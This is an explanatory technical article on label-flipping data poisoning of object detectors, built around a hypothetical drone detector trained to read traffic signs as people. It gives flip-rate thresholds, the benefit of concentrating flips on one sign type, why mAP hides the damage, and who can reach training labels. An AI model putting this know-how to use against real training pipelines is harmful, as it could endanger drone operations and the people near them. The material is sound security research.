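# Label-flipping attacks on object detectors, and what a drone does when it reads a traffic sign as a person

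## Object detectors, their training labels and the drones that use them

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to make a model misbehave. The attacker changes the class labels on training images, such as "traffic sign" or "person", but leaves the images unchanged. The attack matters for object detectors, which find people, vehicles and signs in camera images, because other software acts on their output.

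In a hypothetical attack, somebody relabels traffic signs as "person" in a company's training data for a detector, which is used on drones that fly low along streets to deliver parcels or inspect roads. The trained detector then reports people where signs stand, and the drone stops, detours or refuses to land. This scenario assumes that somebody can get at the labels, that a detector learns the error from them, that the software between the detector and the motors doesn't correct the error, and that the flight goes wrong as a result. Most studies test only one of these assumptions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

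### What a detector outputs and how it learns

An image classifier assigns one class to a whole picture. An object detector returns a list of detections, each with a rectangle around something in the picture (the box), a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is often a poor estimate of the probability that the detection is correct. Among boxes scored 0.8, the share that are correct may be well above or below 80%.

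Developers train the detector on images in which people or other software have already drawn and labelled boxes around objects. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on detectors, represents each annotation as five values: the class, and the coordinates of the box's top-left and bottom-right corners. A sign might appear in the file as "traffic sign, 412, 88, 460, 140". A label flip changes this to "person, 412, 88, 460, 140". The box still fits the sign, and the image file is unchanged.

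In training, the detector predicts boxes for an image, a formula (the loss) scores how far the predictions lie from the annotations, and an optimiser adjusts the model's internal weights to make that score smaller. Zhao, Lang and colleagues give the loss as a sum of three terms:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{cls} + \lambda_2 L_{reg} + \lambda_3 L_{obj}$$

The classification term $L_{cls}$ grows when the predicted class is wrong, the regression term $L_{reg}$ when the box is in the wrong place, and the objectness term $L_{obj}$ when the model misjudges whether a spot holds an object. The factors λ weight the terms. A flipped label gives a false target only to the classification term, so the detector still receives the correct position and size of each sign. This is one reason to expect it to draw accurate boxes around signs but assign them the wrong class.

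A detector typically proposes far more boxes than there are objects, and many of them overlap. It first discards every box whose confidence score is below a threshold, say 0.5. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two squares ten pixels wide are offset sideways by two pixels, they share 80 square pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67.

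Many programs run this suppression separately for each class, so a model trained on flipped labels can list the same sign twice. If it scores the sign 0.7 as "person" and 0.6 as "traffic sign", both entries stay on the final list. If the suppression runs across all classes at once, only the "person" entry remains. Some newer detectors learn to output a single box per object and skip this step.

### Precision, recall and mAP

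Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose the test images contain five people and the detector returns five "person" boxes, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | What is in the box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | person | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | person | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | traffic sign | 0.67 | 0.40 |
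| 0.60 | person | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | tree | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first four boxes, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. The third box is a false person, a "person" detection where no person is present. An operator could remove it by raising the threshold to 0.85, but the drone would then also miss the real person detected with 0.60 confidence, and recall would drop to 0.40. Near people, missing a real person is worse than detecting a false one, so operators cannot rely on a higher threshold to remove false persons.

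Average precision summarizes the whole table in one number. Each correct detection adds its gain in recall times the precision at that row: 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. If the same detector has an average precision of 0.85 on traffic signs and detects no other classes, its mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the two, 0.70. A detection counts as correct only if its class is right and its box overlaps the true one enough. The variant mAP50 requires an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5, and mAP50:95 averages the result over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

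mAP is a weak alarm for an attack on one class. In a detector with 80 classes, the average precision for signs could fall from 0.80 to zero and mAP would lose only 0.01, plus whatever the false persons cost the "person" class. The score also measures agreement with the test labels, whatever those are. If the same annotators labelled the test images and flipped the signs there too, a detector that calls signs people will score well.

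### From camera to flight controller

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how a self-driving road vehicle usually processes sensor data. Software filters and synchronises the data and may fuse data from several sensors. Perception algorithms then detect, classify, locate and track objects, and the results pass to planning and control. A drone that navigates by camera works in much the same way, with a flight controller as the last stage.

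In the running example, the detector puts a box labelled "person, 0.82" around a sign in the camera frame. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next and usually confirms an object only after several matching detections. This removes errors that appear in only a single frame. An error that comes from training is likely to last longer, since the sign looks much the same in the next frame and the detector can make the same mistake again.

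The drone must also estimate the distance to the supposed person. A depth camera or a laser scanner can measure it. A cheaper method calculates the distance from the height of the box in the picture and an assumed real height for the class, so the wrong class also shifts the estimated position. If the software assumes that a person is 1.7 metres tall, it will place a 0.75-metre sign labelled as a person at more than twice its true distance.

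The planner then applies its rules for people, which may require the drone to keep a wider safety margin, hover until the person leaves, or look for another landing place. It sends a path or a velocity to the flight controller, which converts it into motor speeds. The flight controller does not process the image, so it cannot detect that a detour is unnecessary.

A planner that keeps the same distance from every solid obstacle would fly the same path whether the detector labeled a sign correctly or as a person. Data from a second sensor may also contradict the detector's label. How often mistaking a sign for a person changes a flight therefore depends on the drone, and testing the detector alone cannot measure it.

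### Label flipping and its neighbours

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a widely used taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines label flipping as data poisoning by an adversary who can change only the training labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for data with more than two classes, in which the attacker replaces the true label with a random other one. In the running example, the false label is always "person". Traffic sign is therefore the source class, the true class of the relabelled objects, and person is the target class, the false one they receive.

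Two easily confused rates describe the size of such an attack. The flip rate is the share of source-class boxes whose labels are changed, and the poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that is altered. In a training set of 10,000 images with 50,000 boxes, 2,000 of them signs, an attacker might relabel 1,000 signs spread over 600 images. The flip rate is then 50%, and the poisoning rate is 2% if one counts boxes or 6% if one counts images. The attack success rate measures the attack's effect. It is the share of targeted test cases in which the model makes the error the attacker wanted, which here is the share of test signs the model labels "person".

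Related attacks differ in what the attacker has to touch:

| Attack | Training images | Training labels | When the drone flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | untouched | false | attacker does nothing |
| Backdoor, usual form | some carry a trigger | false on those images | trigger must be in view |
| Clean-label poisoning | altered | correct | depends on the attack |
| Attack on a finished model's input | untouched | correct | attacker alters the scene or the picture |

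A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, a visual pattern such as a sticker. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. The plain label flip in the running example has no trigger and affects signs in general, which makes it easier to notice.

The categories overlap, however. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as needing control of both training and test data, with the trigger present in both, but FLIP, a method from 2023, plants a backdoor by changing only the training labels. It first trains models on data with a conventional backdoor, then searches for a set of false labels on clean images that pushes a new model along the same course of training. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures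 with one label each and no boxes. They flipped 1,500 of 50,000 labels, or 3%. When the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, the model assigned 99.7% of test images with the trigger to the attacker's class. With a small patch in the corner, the figure was only 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% that FLIP's inventors had published, so the method's strength seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

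*Mirage* (2026) describes a backdoor attack that leaves the training labels correct. The attacker attaches a physical patch to objects that a laser scanner records, without changing their classes or boxes, and aims to make the trained detector misclassify any object that later carries the patch. An inspector who compares the labels with the objects will find no mismatch. A flipped label does create a mismatch, such as the label "person" on a box around a sign, but someone has to open the right image to see it, and MS-COCO, a standard dataset for detectors, has 118,287 training images.

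Attacks on a finished model's input do not change its training data. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Such an attacker has to be near the sign or have another way to alter the camera image, whereas someone who flips labels can do so months earlier and from another continent.

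The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and involved software that generates signatures for computer worms. In 2011 Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of examples by a boundary with the widest possible margin, by flipping training labels either at random or by careful choice. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the carefully chosen flips did damage even where the training method was meant to resist errors. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues stamped a small pattern on some training images and changed their labels to a target class, creating the first backdoor of this kind. They tested it on traffic-sign detection, among other tasks.

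### Who can change the labels

An attacker needs little more than write access to the labels before training. Vassilev and colleagues class simple label flipping as a black-box attack, meaning it works without knowledge of the model's design or parameters.

Annotation contractors have that access as part of the job. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by the Dutch research centre SOMO of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for such work. Some of these firms employ their annotators, others pay independent contractors by the task, and the work may pass through further subsidiaries, so a developer may not know who labelled a particular box. Zhao, Lang and colleagues assume that the victim audits the data and outsources only the annotation, so the attacker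 can change only the labels.

In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who has worked on models for several AI companies admits to sometimes choosing the worst chatbot answers on purpose to spoil the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. In a labelling project where only one annotator draws each box, there are no other labels for the same object to offset a false one.

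Outsiders may reach the labels by breaking into a supplier. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, a training-data firm, after hackers attacked the firm. The known losses were internal messages, ticketing information and videos, but there was no report of altered labels.

Attackers can also tamper with public datasets. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies at home and abroad, warns about datasets that are only lists of links, because anyone who buys an expired web domain on the list controls what later users download from it. The agencies estimate that effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. These figures concern replaced content, but a detector's box labels usually sit in a separate annotation file, so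 the nearer danger for label flipping is a doctored copy of that file or a volunteer's false contribution to it. If the original curator has published a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file), users can detect a doctored copy, but not labels that were false from the start.

Anyone at the developer's organisation who can edit the stored dataset can also edit its labels, and the NSA guidance calls for protection against insiders from the moment the data arrives. In 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model (Fortune, 2024). The case suggests that insiders sometimes interfere with training, but nothing in it points to flipped labels.

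Finally, developers often have an existing "teacher" model, rather than a human annotator, label new footage, and then retrain the detector on the result. Some proposals have a drone do this in flight. An attacker who cannot edit the labels can try to make the labeller produce wrong ones. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes such an attack on malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of antivirus programs. The attacker submits modified files to the labelling service and observes the labels it returns, without any knowledge of the detector trained on them. One aim is to have harmless software classed as malicious, a false alarm much like a sign classed as a person. This is not strictly label flipping, since the attacker alters the example and the labeller makes the error, but the false label still ends up in the training set.

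Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world and list only a few cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter, and the malware service VirusTotal. None of these is an object detector. In each case, attackers poisoned a released system that kept learning from new data. A drone fleet that retrains on its own footage is vulnerable in the same way. If the developer instead trains the detector once and then freezes it, attackers can poison it only before that point.

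## Theory: what a detector learns from flipped labels

Suppose an attacker relabels a random share r of the traffic signs in the training data as "person". The data then contains many similar pictures of signs, some labelled "traffic sign" and some "person", and no single set of scores can match all the labels. The loss function determines which scores are the best compromise.

### The probability of the recorded label

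Detectors commonly train their class scores with cross-entropy, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the score for the recorded label. If the label is "person", the loss is 0.11 when the model gives "person" a score of 0.9 and 2.30 when it gives a score of 0.1.

Take clear pictures of signs, and let q be the model's score for "person" and 1 − q its score for "traffic sign". A share r of the pictures has the label "person", so the average loss is

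$$L(q) = -r\log q - (1-r)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve, $-r/q + (1-r)/(1-q)$, is zero only at q = r, and the loss rises on either side of that point. The scores that minimize the loss for a sign are therefore r for "person" and 1 − r for "traffic sign".

The result holds for any number of classes. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) splits the expected cross-entropy into the entropy of the recorded labels and a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy does not depend on the model. The divergence measures the gap between the model's scores and the label probabilities, and is zero only when the two agree. This makes cross-entropy a "strictly proper" loss, a term used in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020). A model that minimises it learns the probability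 of the recorded label given the image, whether or not that label is correct.

The attack doesn't change the labels of real people, so the ideal "person" score for a clear picture of a person is still 1. In theory, the flips cause false detections of people without causing the detector to miss real ones.

Many signs in drone footage are small or blurred, and an ideal model would be unsure of them even with correct labels. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, give a general rule for such cases. To find the probability of a recorded label, one multiplies the probability of each true class by the chance that an object of that class receives the label, and adds up the results. If an object is a sign with probability s and a person with probability p, the ideal scores after the flips are

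$$\text{person: } p + rs \qquad\qquad \text{traffic sign: } (1-r)s$$

Suppose an attacker relabels a fraction r of the signs in the training data as "person", and a detector trained on clean labels would give an image a score of s for "sign" and p for "person". A detector trained on the flipped labels scores "person" higher once r exceeds (s − p)/(2s). This threshold is 0.5 for a clear sign (s = 1, p = 0) but only 0.29 for a blurred one with s = 0.7 and p = 0.3, so blurred signs change class first as r rises.

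The poisoned labels alone do not reveal an attack. If 30% of the labels on a certain kind of picture are "person", an attacker may have flipped them, or honest annotators may have disagreed about a hard case. According to *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, nobody can recover both the flip rates and the true class probabilities from such labels without further assumptions.

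### When a wrong score becomes a false person

Detectors that keep only the top class for each box read a clear sign correctly when r is below 0.5 and as a person when r is above 0.5. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of classes if every flipped sign gets the same false label. Oyen and colleagues show that it rises to 2/3 if the attacker spreads the false labels evenly over two classes, and to 0.9 with nine. Using "person" as the only false label therefore requires the fewest flipped labels to make the detector misread signs, and only this choice makes it read all the misread signs as people.

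Flips below the tipping point still make learning harder. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) measure this with the "relative signal strength", which is the top class's lead over a rival under the flipped labels divided by its lead under the true ones, using the rival that gives the lowest ratio. For a clear sign, the strength is 1 − 2r, where r is the flip rate, so a flip rate of 0.4 gives a strength of 0.2. Their upper bound on the extra error is inversely proportional to both the signal strength and the square root of the number of training examples, so at a strength of 0.2 the same guarantee requires 25 times as many examples as with clean labels. Above the tipping point the strength is zero, and no method that learns only from the poisoned labels can be relied on to recover the true class.

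Other detectors, such as the widely used YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), score each class with its own yes-or-no classifier, trained with binary cross-entropy. Redmon and Farhadi chose this design because some datasets give one object several valid labels, such as "Woman" and "Person". The derivation above applies to each class separately, so a sign again scores r for "person" and 1 − r for "traffic sign". If the program lists every class above a confidence threshold such as 0.25, a false person appears once r passes 0.25, usually alongside the correct "traffic sign" entry. If the program first multiplies the class score by an objectness score of 0.9, r must pass 0.28.

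An illustrative training set has 4,000 sign boxes and 20,000 person boxes, and an attacker relabels 2,400 of the signs as "person". The flip rate is 0.6, and the poisoning rate is 10% of all boxes. The set now has 22,400 boxes labelled "person", of which 10.7% contain signs. The table shows the ideal outcome for a clear sign at this and three other flip rates.

| Signs relabelled | Score for "person" | Score for "traffic sign" | If only the top class is kept | If every class above 0.25 is kept |
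|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.90 | sign | sign |
| 1,200 | 0.30 | 0.70 | sign | sign and person |
| 2,400 | 0.60 | 0.40 | person | sign and person |
| 3,200 | 0.80 | 0.20 | person | person |

The attacker needs just over 2,000 flips against the first kind of program and just over 1,000 against the second.

Some detectors replace cross-entropy with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already scores well. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that this loss is not strictly proper, so its ideal scores can differ from the label probabilities. By their formula, with two classes and the focusing parameter γ set to 2, the ideal "person" score for a sign reaches 0.25 at a flip rate of only about 0.05. At a threshold of 0.25, about 200 flips would be enough in the example, instead of 1,000. The number will be different for detectors that weight positive and negative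 examples differently. Focal loss preserves the order of the classes, so the top class still changes at a flip rate of 0.5.

### Why the box stays on the sign

The box and objectness terms of the loss still receive correct targets. In Redmon and Farhadi's design, for example, the objectness target is 1 for the preset box that overlaps the annotated object most, whatever the object's class label.

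A detector trained on flipped labels is expected to make classification errors, which *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, defines as boxes that overlap a real object with an IoU of at least 0.5 but name the wrong class. *TIDE* separates these from localisation errors, where the class is right but the box is poorly placed, and background errors, where the box contains no object.

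In practice the separation is incomplete. In *Universal Noise Annotation*, Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) trained Faster R-CNN, a common detector, on MS-COCO after changing 20% of the class labels at random. They used TIDE to estimate how many points of mAP50 the detector would gain if each type of error were removed on its own. The estimate for classification errors rose from 3.8 points with clean labels to 4.8, but it also rose from 7.0 to 7.6 for localisation errors and from 8.0 to 8.7 for missed objects.

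One likely reason is that the three loss terms adjust many of the same weights, so a false class target also disturbs what the detector learns about position. Some versions of Faster R-CNN also learn separate box corrections for each class, and in those a sign labeled as a person trains the corrections for people. Flipping one class into one other may affect the boxes less, but Ryoo and colleagues disturbed all 80 classes at once, so their experiment doesn't test that.

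### Random and concentrated flips

For a given sign, r is the share of flipped labels among training pictures that look like it. An attacker can raise that share for one kind of sign without changing the labels on other kinds.

Suppose 400 of the 4,000 signs in the example are stop signs. If the attacker spreads 240 flips over all signs at random, r is 0.06 for every kind of sign and no clear sign changes class. Putting all 240 on stop signs raises r to 0.6 for stop signs, and an ideal detector then reads every clear stop sign as a person. It still reads the other signs correctly because their labels are unchanged. To get the same effect on stop signs with random flips, the attacker would have to flip 2,400 labels.

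Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, compared random and concentrated label changes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels changed at random, their network still reached almost 100% accuracy. To concentrate the changes, they grouped the images of each digit by similarity, using the internal features of a network trained on clean data, and gave one whole group the same false label. With about 20% of labels changed this way, accuracy fell to about 80%, so the share of digits the network misread roughly matched the share in the relabelled groups.

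They explain this by comparing the network to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the most common label among the most similar training images. A few random flips rarely outnumber the correct labels in that neighbourhood, whereas a concentrated attack fills the whole neighbourhood with flipped labels. The network's scores for a test image were also close to the mix of labels among the image's neighbours, as the derivation predicts.

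Concentrating flipped labels on one kind of sign works only if the network can tell that kind from the rest, but the training labels don't have to name it. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and objects, with 30% of the cats relabelled as objects. Almost all of the network's errors on new pictures were on cats, even though there was no "cat" label. A detector with a single "traffic sign" class could likewise learn an error that affects only stop signs.

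The damage also depends on which pictures are mislabeled. Oyen and colleagues calculate that flips do the most harm on clear examples of a class, far from the boundary with any other. Flips near a boundary mostly affect pictures that were already ambiguous. In their tests, flipping clear examples markedly lowered a small network's accuracy at noise levels of just 10% and 20%. These tests used artificial points in two dimensions, so they support the principle but do not show how many flipped labels it would take to harm a detector. For signs, the principle suggests that flips on sharp, frontal views would do the most damage.

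An attacker can also search for the most damaging flips. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, retrained a simple linear classifier for every candidate flip, kept the flip that did the most damage, and repeated this. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate rose by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 on three datasets. They did not compare this with random flips, so the experiment does not show how much the search contributed. Choosing 20 flips among 100 training examples this way takes 1,810 training runs, which would be impractical for a detector. An attacker who relabels one kind of sign does not need to search and only has to be able to recognise that sign.

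### How real networks depart from the ideal

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a model that finds the lowest possible average loss. Real networks train on limited data and have enough capacity to memorise it. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that a deep network can memorise poisoned examples with little loss of performance on clean ones.

Memorisation removes the sharp tipping point. In the cat experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal trained their network until it reproduced every training label, including the false ones. An ideal classifier would have ignored the 30% minority of false labels, but this one called about 30% of new cats objects. In another test, they relabelled images of one CIFAR-10 class as another at rates from 0 to 100%. An ideal classifier's error rate on that class would jump from 0 to 100% when the flip rate passed 50%, but the network's rose almost in proportion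 to the flip rate.

A nearest-neighbour classifier that looks at only one neighbour behaves this way. If 10% of the signs in the training data have false labels, about 10% of new signs will have a mislabelled sign as their closest match. Memorisation therefore helps the attacker at low flip rates and hinders the attacker at high ones. Among detectors that keep only the top class, a memorising one would misread about 10% of signs after 400 flips in the running example and about 60% after 2,400. An ideal one would misread no clear signs after 400 flips and every clear sign after 2,400.

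Early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every label, brings back the tipping point. Nakkiran and Bansal found that a network stopped early did not reproduce the 30% error. Drory and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out images no longer improved, and their networks resisted one-to-one flips until the noise level neared 50%. Whether a detector has a tipping point may therefore depend on how long its developers train it, which an attacker may not know in advance.

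Pretraining also moves a model towards the ideal. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of DINOv2, a network that had learned image features without labels, and left DINOv2 itself unchanged. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled 40% of the images, this classifier was right on 95.7% of correctly labelled test images. When they instead trained all of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the noisy labels, it got steadily worse as the noise increased.

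This protection has limits against a deliberate attack. Flips change a near-ideal model's top prediction once their rate passes the tipping point, and an attacker who concentrates them can pass that point even when the overall flip rate is low. If the program lists every class that scores above 0.25, a near-ideal model will also report a false person on clear signs at a flip rate of 0.3. Developers usually fine-tune a detector from pretrained weights, so it may not behave like either of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared.

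Class imbalance matters most for unclear pictures. The probability that a blurred shape is a person depends on how well the shape fits a person and on how common people are in the data. In the running example, people outnumber signs by five to one. If a blurred shape fits a sign ten times better than a person, the odds are two to one in favour of a sign, and the detector switches to calling it a person at a flip rate of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a clear sign. A rare class also leaves the network fewer correct examples after the attack. If signs had only 100 boxes, a flip rate of 0.4 would leave 60 correctly labelled.

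### How overall scores hide the damage

If an attack on a ten-class detector lowers the average precision for signs from 0.70 to 0.05, the mean average precision (mAP) falls by 0.65 / 10 = 0.065. Signs misread as persons may also lower the average precision for persons.

Suppose the test images contain 2,000 people and the clean detector returns 1,900 "person" boxes, 1,800 of them true and 100 false. Its precision is 1,800 / 1,900 = 0.947. The poisoned detector returns the same boxes plus 360 signs misread as people. Its precision is 1,800 / 2,260 = 0.796, so about one "person" box in five is false, up from about one in nineteen.

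The effect on average precision for people depends on where the misread signs rank by confidence. If false boxes are spread evenly through the ranking, precision is the same at every step, and average precision equals precision times the recall of 0.90. Average precision then falls from 0.853 to 0.717, which lowers mAP by another 0.014 and brings the total loss to 0.079. If every misread sign scores lower than every true detection, average precision for people does not change, and the total loss stays at 0.065.

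The ideal scores suggest the second case. At a flip rate of 0.6, a misread sign scores 0.6 for "person" and a clear picture of a real person scores close to 1. Most misread signs would therefore rank below most real people, but a drone with a threshold of 0.5 would react to both.

At lower flip rates, the attack can leave mAP almost unchanged. Redmon and Farhadi point out that the metric depends only on the order of detections within each class. At a flip rate of 0.3, the ideal score of every clear sign falls from 1 to 0.7, but the order of the signs does not change. The false persons score 0.3 and rank below nearly all real people. A program that lists every class above 0.25 would therefore report a person at each clear sign, even though the detector's mAP had hardly fallen. Ryoo and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their experiments: wrong labels lowered the detector's confidence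 scores, and mAP did not fully reflect the drop.

A drop of 0.065 or more would probably alarm a developer who had an earlier, clean version of the detector to compare against. Someone training on the poisoned data for the first time has no such baseline and might blame the model or a hard dataset.

Overall accuracy, the usual score for image classifiers, hides damage to rare classes instead. It is the average of the class accuracies $a_c$, each weighted by the share $\beta_c$ of test cases in that class:

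$$A = \sum_c \beta_c\, a_c$$

If signs make up a share β of the test set and an attack lowers their accuracy from a to a′ without affecting the other classes, overall accuracy falls by β(a − a′). Since a − a′ can't exceed 1, the loss is at most β. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) states this bound for a classifier of vehicle sounds. If signs make up 3% of the test cases and their accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.05, overall accuracy falls by 0.027. Accuracy counts a misread sign once, while mAP also counts it as an error in the "person" class.

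An attack on a common class is harder to hide, because the bound allows a larger drop in the overall score. Signs make up a sixth of the boxes in the running example, so if the test set has the same mix, losing them completely could lower the score by up to 0.167. Testing each class separately would reveal the collapse even for a rare class, but only if the test labels are correct. If the attacker has also relabelled 60% of the test signs as people, a model that calls every sign a person will score 60% on those signs, while one that reads every sign correctly will score 40%.

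## Training experiments with wrong class labels

Researchers have trained many models on wrong class labels, but mostly to study accidental annotation mistakes. They usually report an average score and seldom count how often a model mistakes one class for another, so their results provide little direct evidence about models confusing signs with people.

### Poisoned images in a drone study

The published study closest in subject to the running example is *AI Robustness against Attacks in City-Scale Autonomous Drone Deployments* (2024), by Ottun, Akintola and colleagues. They analyse how poisoning affects autonomous drones and try to detect it with explainable AI, a group of methods that estimate which parts of an input led to a model's output. Ottun's doctoral thesis, *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight* (2025), includes this work and describes the experiments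 in detail.

The drones in these experiments look for litter. Their model was an image classifier, a convolutional network that assigned each picture to one of six classes: glass, paper, cardboard, metal, plastic or trash. It had no class for traffic signs or people. The pictures came from TrashNet, a public set of 2,527 litter photographs, with 2,276 used for training and the rest for testing. Ottun poisoned between 10% and 40% of the data without changing the labels, either by blurring pictures or by steganography, which hides extra information in the bits of an image file.

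| Share of data poisoned | Accuracy with blurring | Accuracy with steganography |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Accuracy fell and then partly recovered as the poisoned share grew. Ottun attributes this to poisoned patterns dominating what the model learns once there are enough of them. Chance may also play a part, because with about 250 test pictures, an accuracy of 0.6 can be off by 0.06 in either direction, and results also vary between training runs of the same network.

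In a smaller experiment, a drone's thermal camera filmed a plastic bottle, a face mask and a cardboard cup, and the software timed how long each object's heat took to fade. Blurring 40% of the data cut the measured time for the cup from 72.5 to 22.9 seconds. Steganography had no effect in this experiment, although it had lowered the classifier's accuracy more than blurring did when each was applied to 10% of the data.

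Ottun then tried three explanation methods on the classifier. LIME divides a picture into patches and estimates how much each patch contributed to the prediction. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed. Occlusion sensitivity covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the prediction changes. For ten test pictures per class, Ottun measured how widely the values for the poisoned pixels varied (their standard deviation divided by their mean), and treated a wider spread as a sign that the method revealed the poisoning better. The averages for LIME, occlusion and SHAP were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.17 with blurring, and 0.22, 0.26 and 0.10 with steganography. Ottun writes that the spread was larger for steganography, but all three averages were larger for blurring.

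Ottun acknowledges that the methods have practical limits. The analyst needs some prior idea of the attack, the computation is slow, and the drone has to return to the laboratory.

Label flipping adds a more basic difficulty, because there are no altered pixels to find. If a detector had learned to classify signs as people, an explanation map for one of its false "person" detections would probably highlight the sign, as would a map for a correct "traffic sign" detection. The analyst would learn only that the detection was based on the sign, which the position of the box already shows.

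Ottun mentions "a traffic sign mistaken for a person" only as an example of what label flipping could cause, and does not measure it. Later in the thesis, Ottun tests flipped labels on litter pictures spread over several devices. Those results appear below with other work on networked drones.

### Random errors in detector labels

Most of the evidence on detectors comes from experiments that imitate careless annotators. Researchers take a dataset with good labels, pick a share of the boxes at random, and give each one a random wrong class.

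Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*, trained detectors with wrong class labels on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes. Ryoo and colleagues used MS-COCO, which has 80 classes. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, used AI-TOD-v2.0, a set of 28,036 aerial images in which the average object is 12.7 pixels across. They tested Faster R-CNN and FCOS, a detector that predicts boxes from points in the image without preset boxes.

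| Study | Detector | mAP with correct classes | 20% of classes wrong | 40% of classes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 75.5 | 70.7 | 66.9 |
| Ryoo and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 35.0 | not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 17.0 | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | FCOS | 15.8 | 14.9 | 13.7 |

The mAP values differ between rows because the datasets differ in difficulty and because Li and colleagues report the more lenient mAP50. They also randomly shifted the edges of every box by up to 20% of its width or height, even in the run with correct classes. The relative losses are still similar. Detectors lost 6% to 8% of their mAP with 20% of the classes wrong, and 11% to 17% with 40% wrong.

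These losses are small for so many false labels because the errors are spread across many classes. When Ryoo and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in MS-COCO, each of the 79 wrong classes received on average an equal share of the changes. MS-COCO has a class for stop signs and one for people, so only about one stop sign in 400 would have been relabeled "person". An attacker who relabeled 20% of the stop signs as people would produce about 80 times as many of these false labels. Experiments with random errors therefore give a poor estimate of what a directed attack can do, and probably underestimate it.

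Ryoo and colleagues compared wrong classes with other annotation mistakes. An error rate of 20% lowered mAP by 2.4 points when the classes were wrong, 2.0 when the boxes were badly placed, 1.3 when boxes were missing, and 0.9 when the annotations included boxes around nothing. The researchers suggest that a wrong class does more harm because it interferes with what the detector learns from correct labels.

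Combining all four kinds of mistake at 20% each caused a loss of 10.8 points, well above the sum of their separate losses. At 5% each, the combined loss was about equal to the sum. An attack may therefore do more damage to a dataset that already has many mistakes than to a clean one, although the experiment did not vary the rate of wrong class labels while holding the other mistakes fixed.

The detector's design made a large difference under the combined errors. At 40%, Faster R-CNN fell from 37.4 to 1.0, while FCOS fell from 36.5 to 9.0. Ryoo and colleagues point out that the first of Faster R-CNN's two stages, which proposes regions, also learns from the faulty annotations. A plain label flip leaves the box positions correct, so this weakness may matter less in that case.

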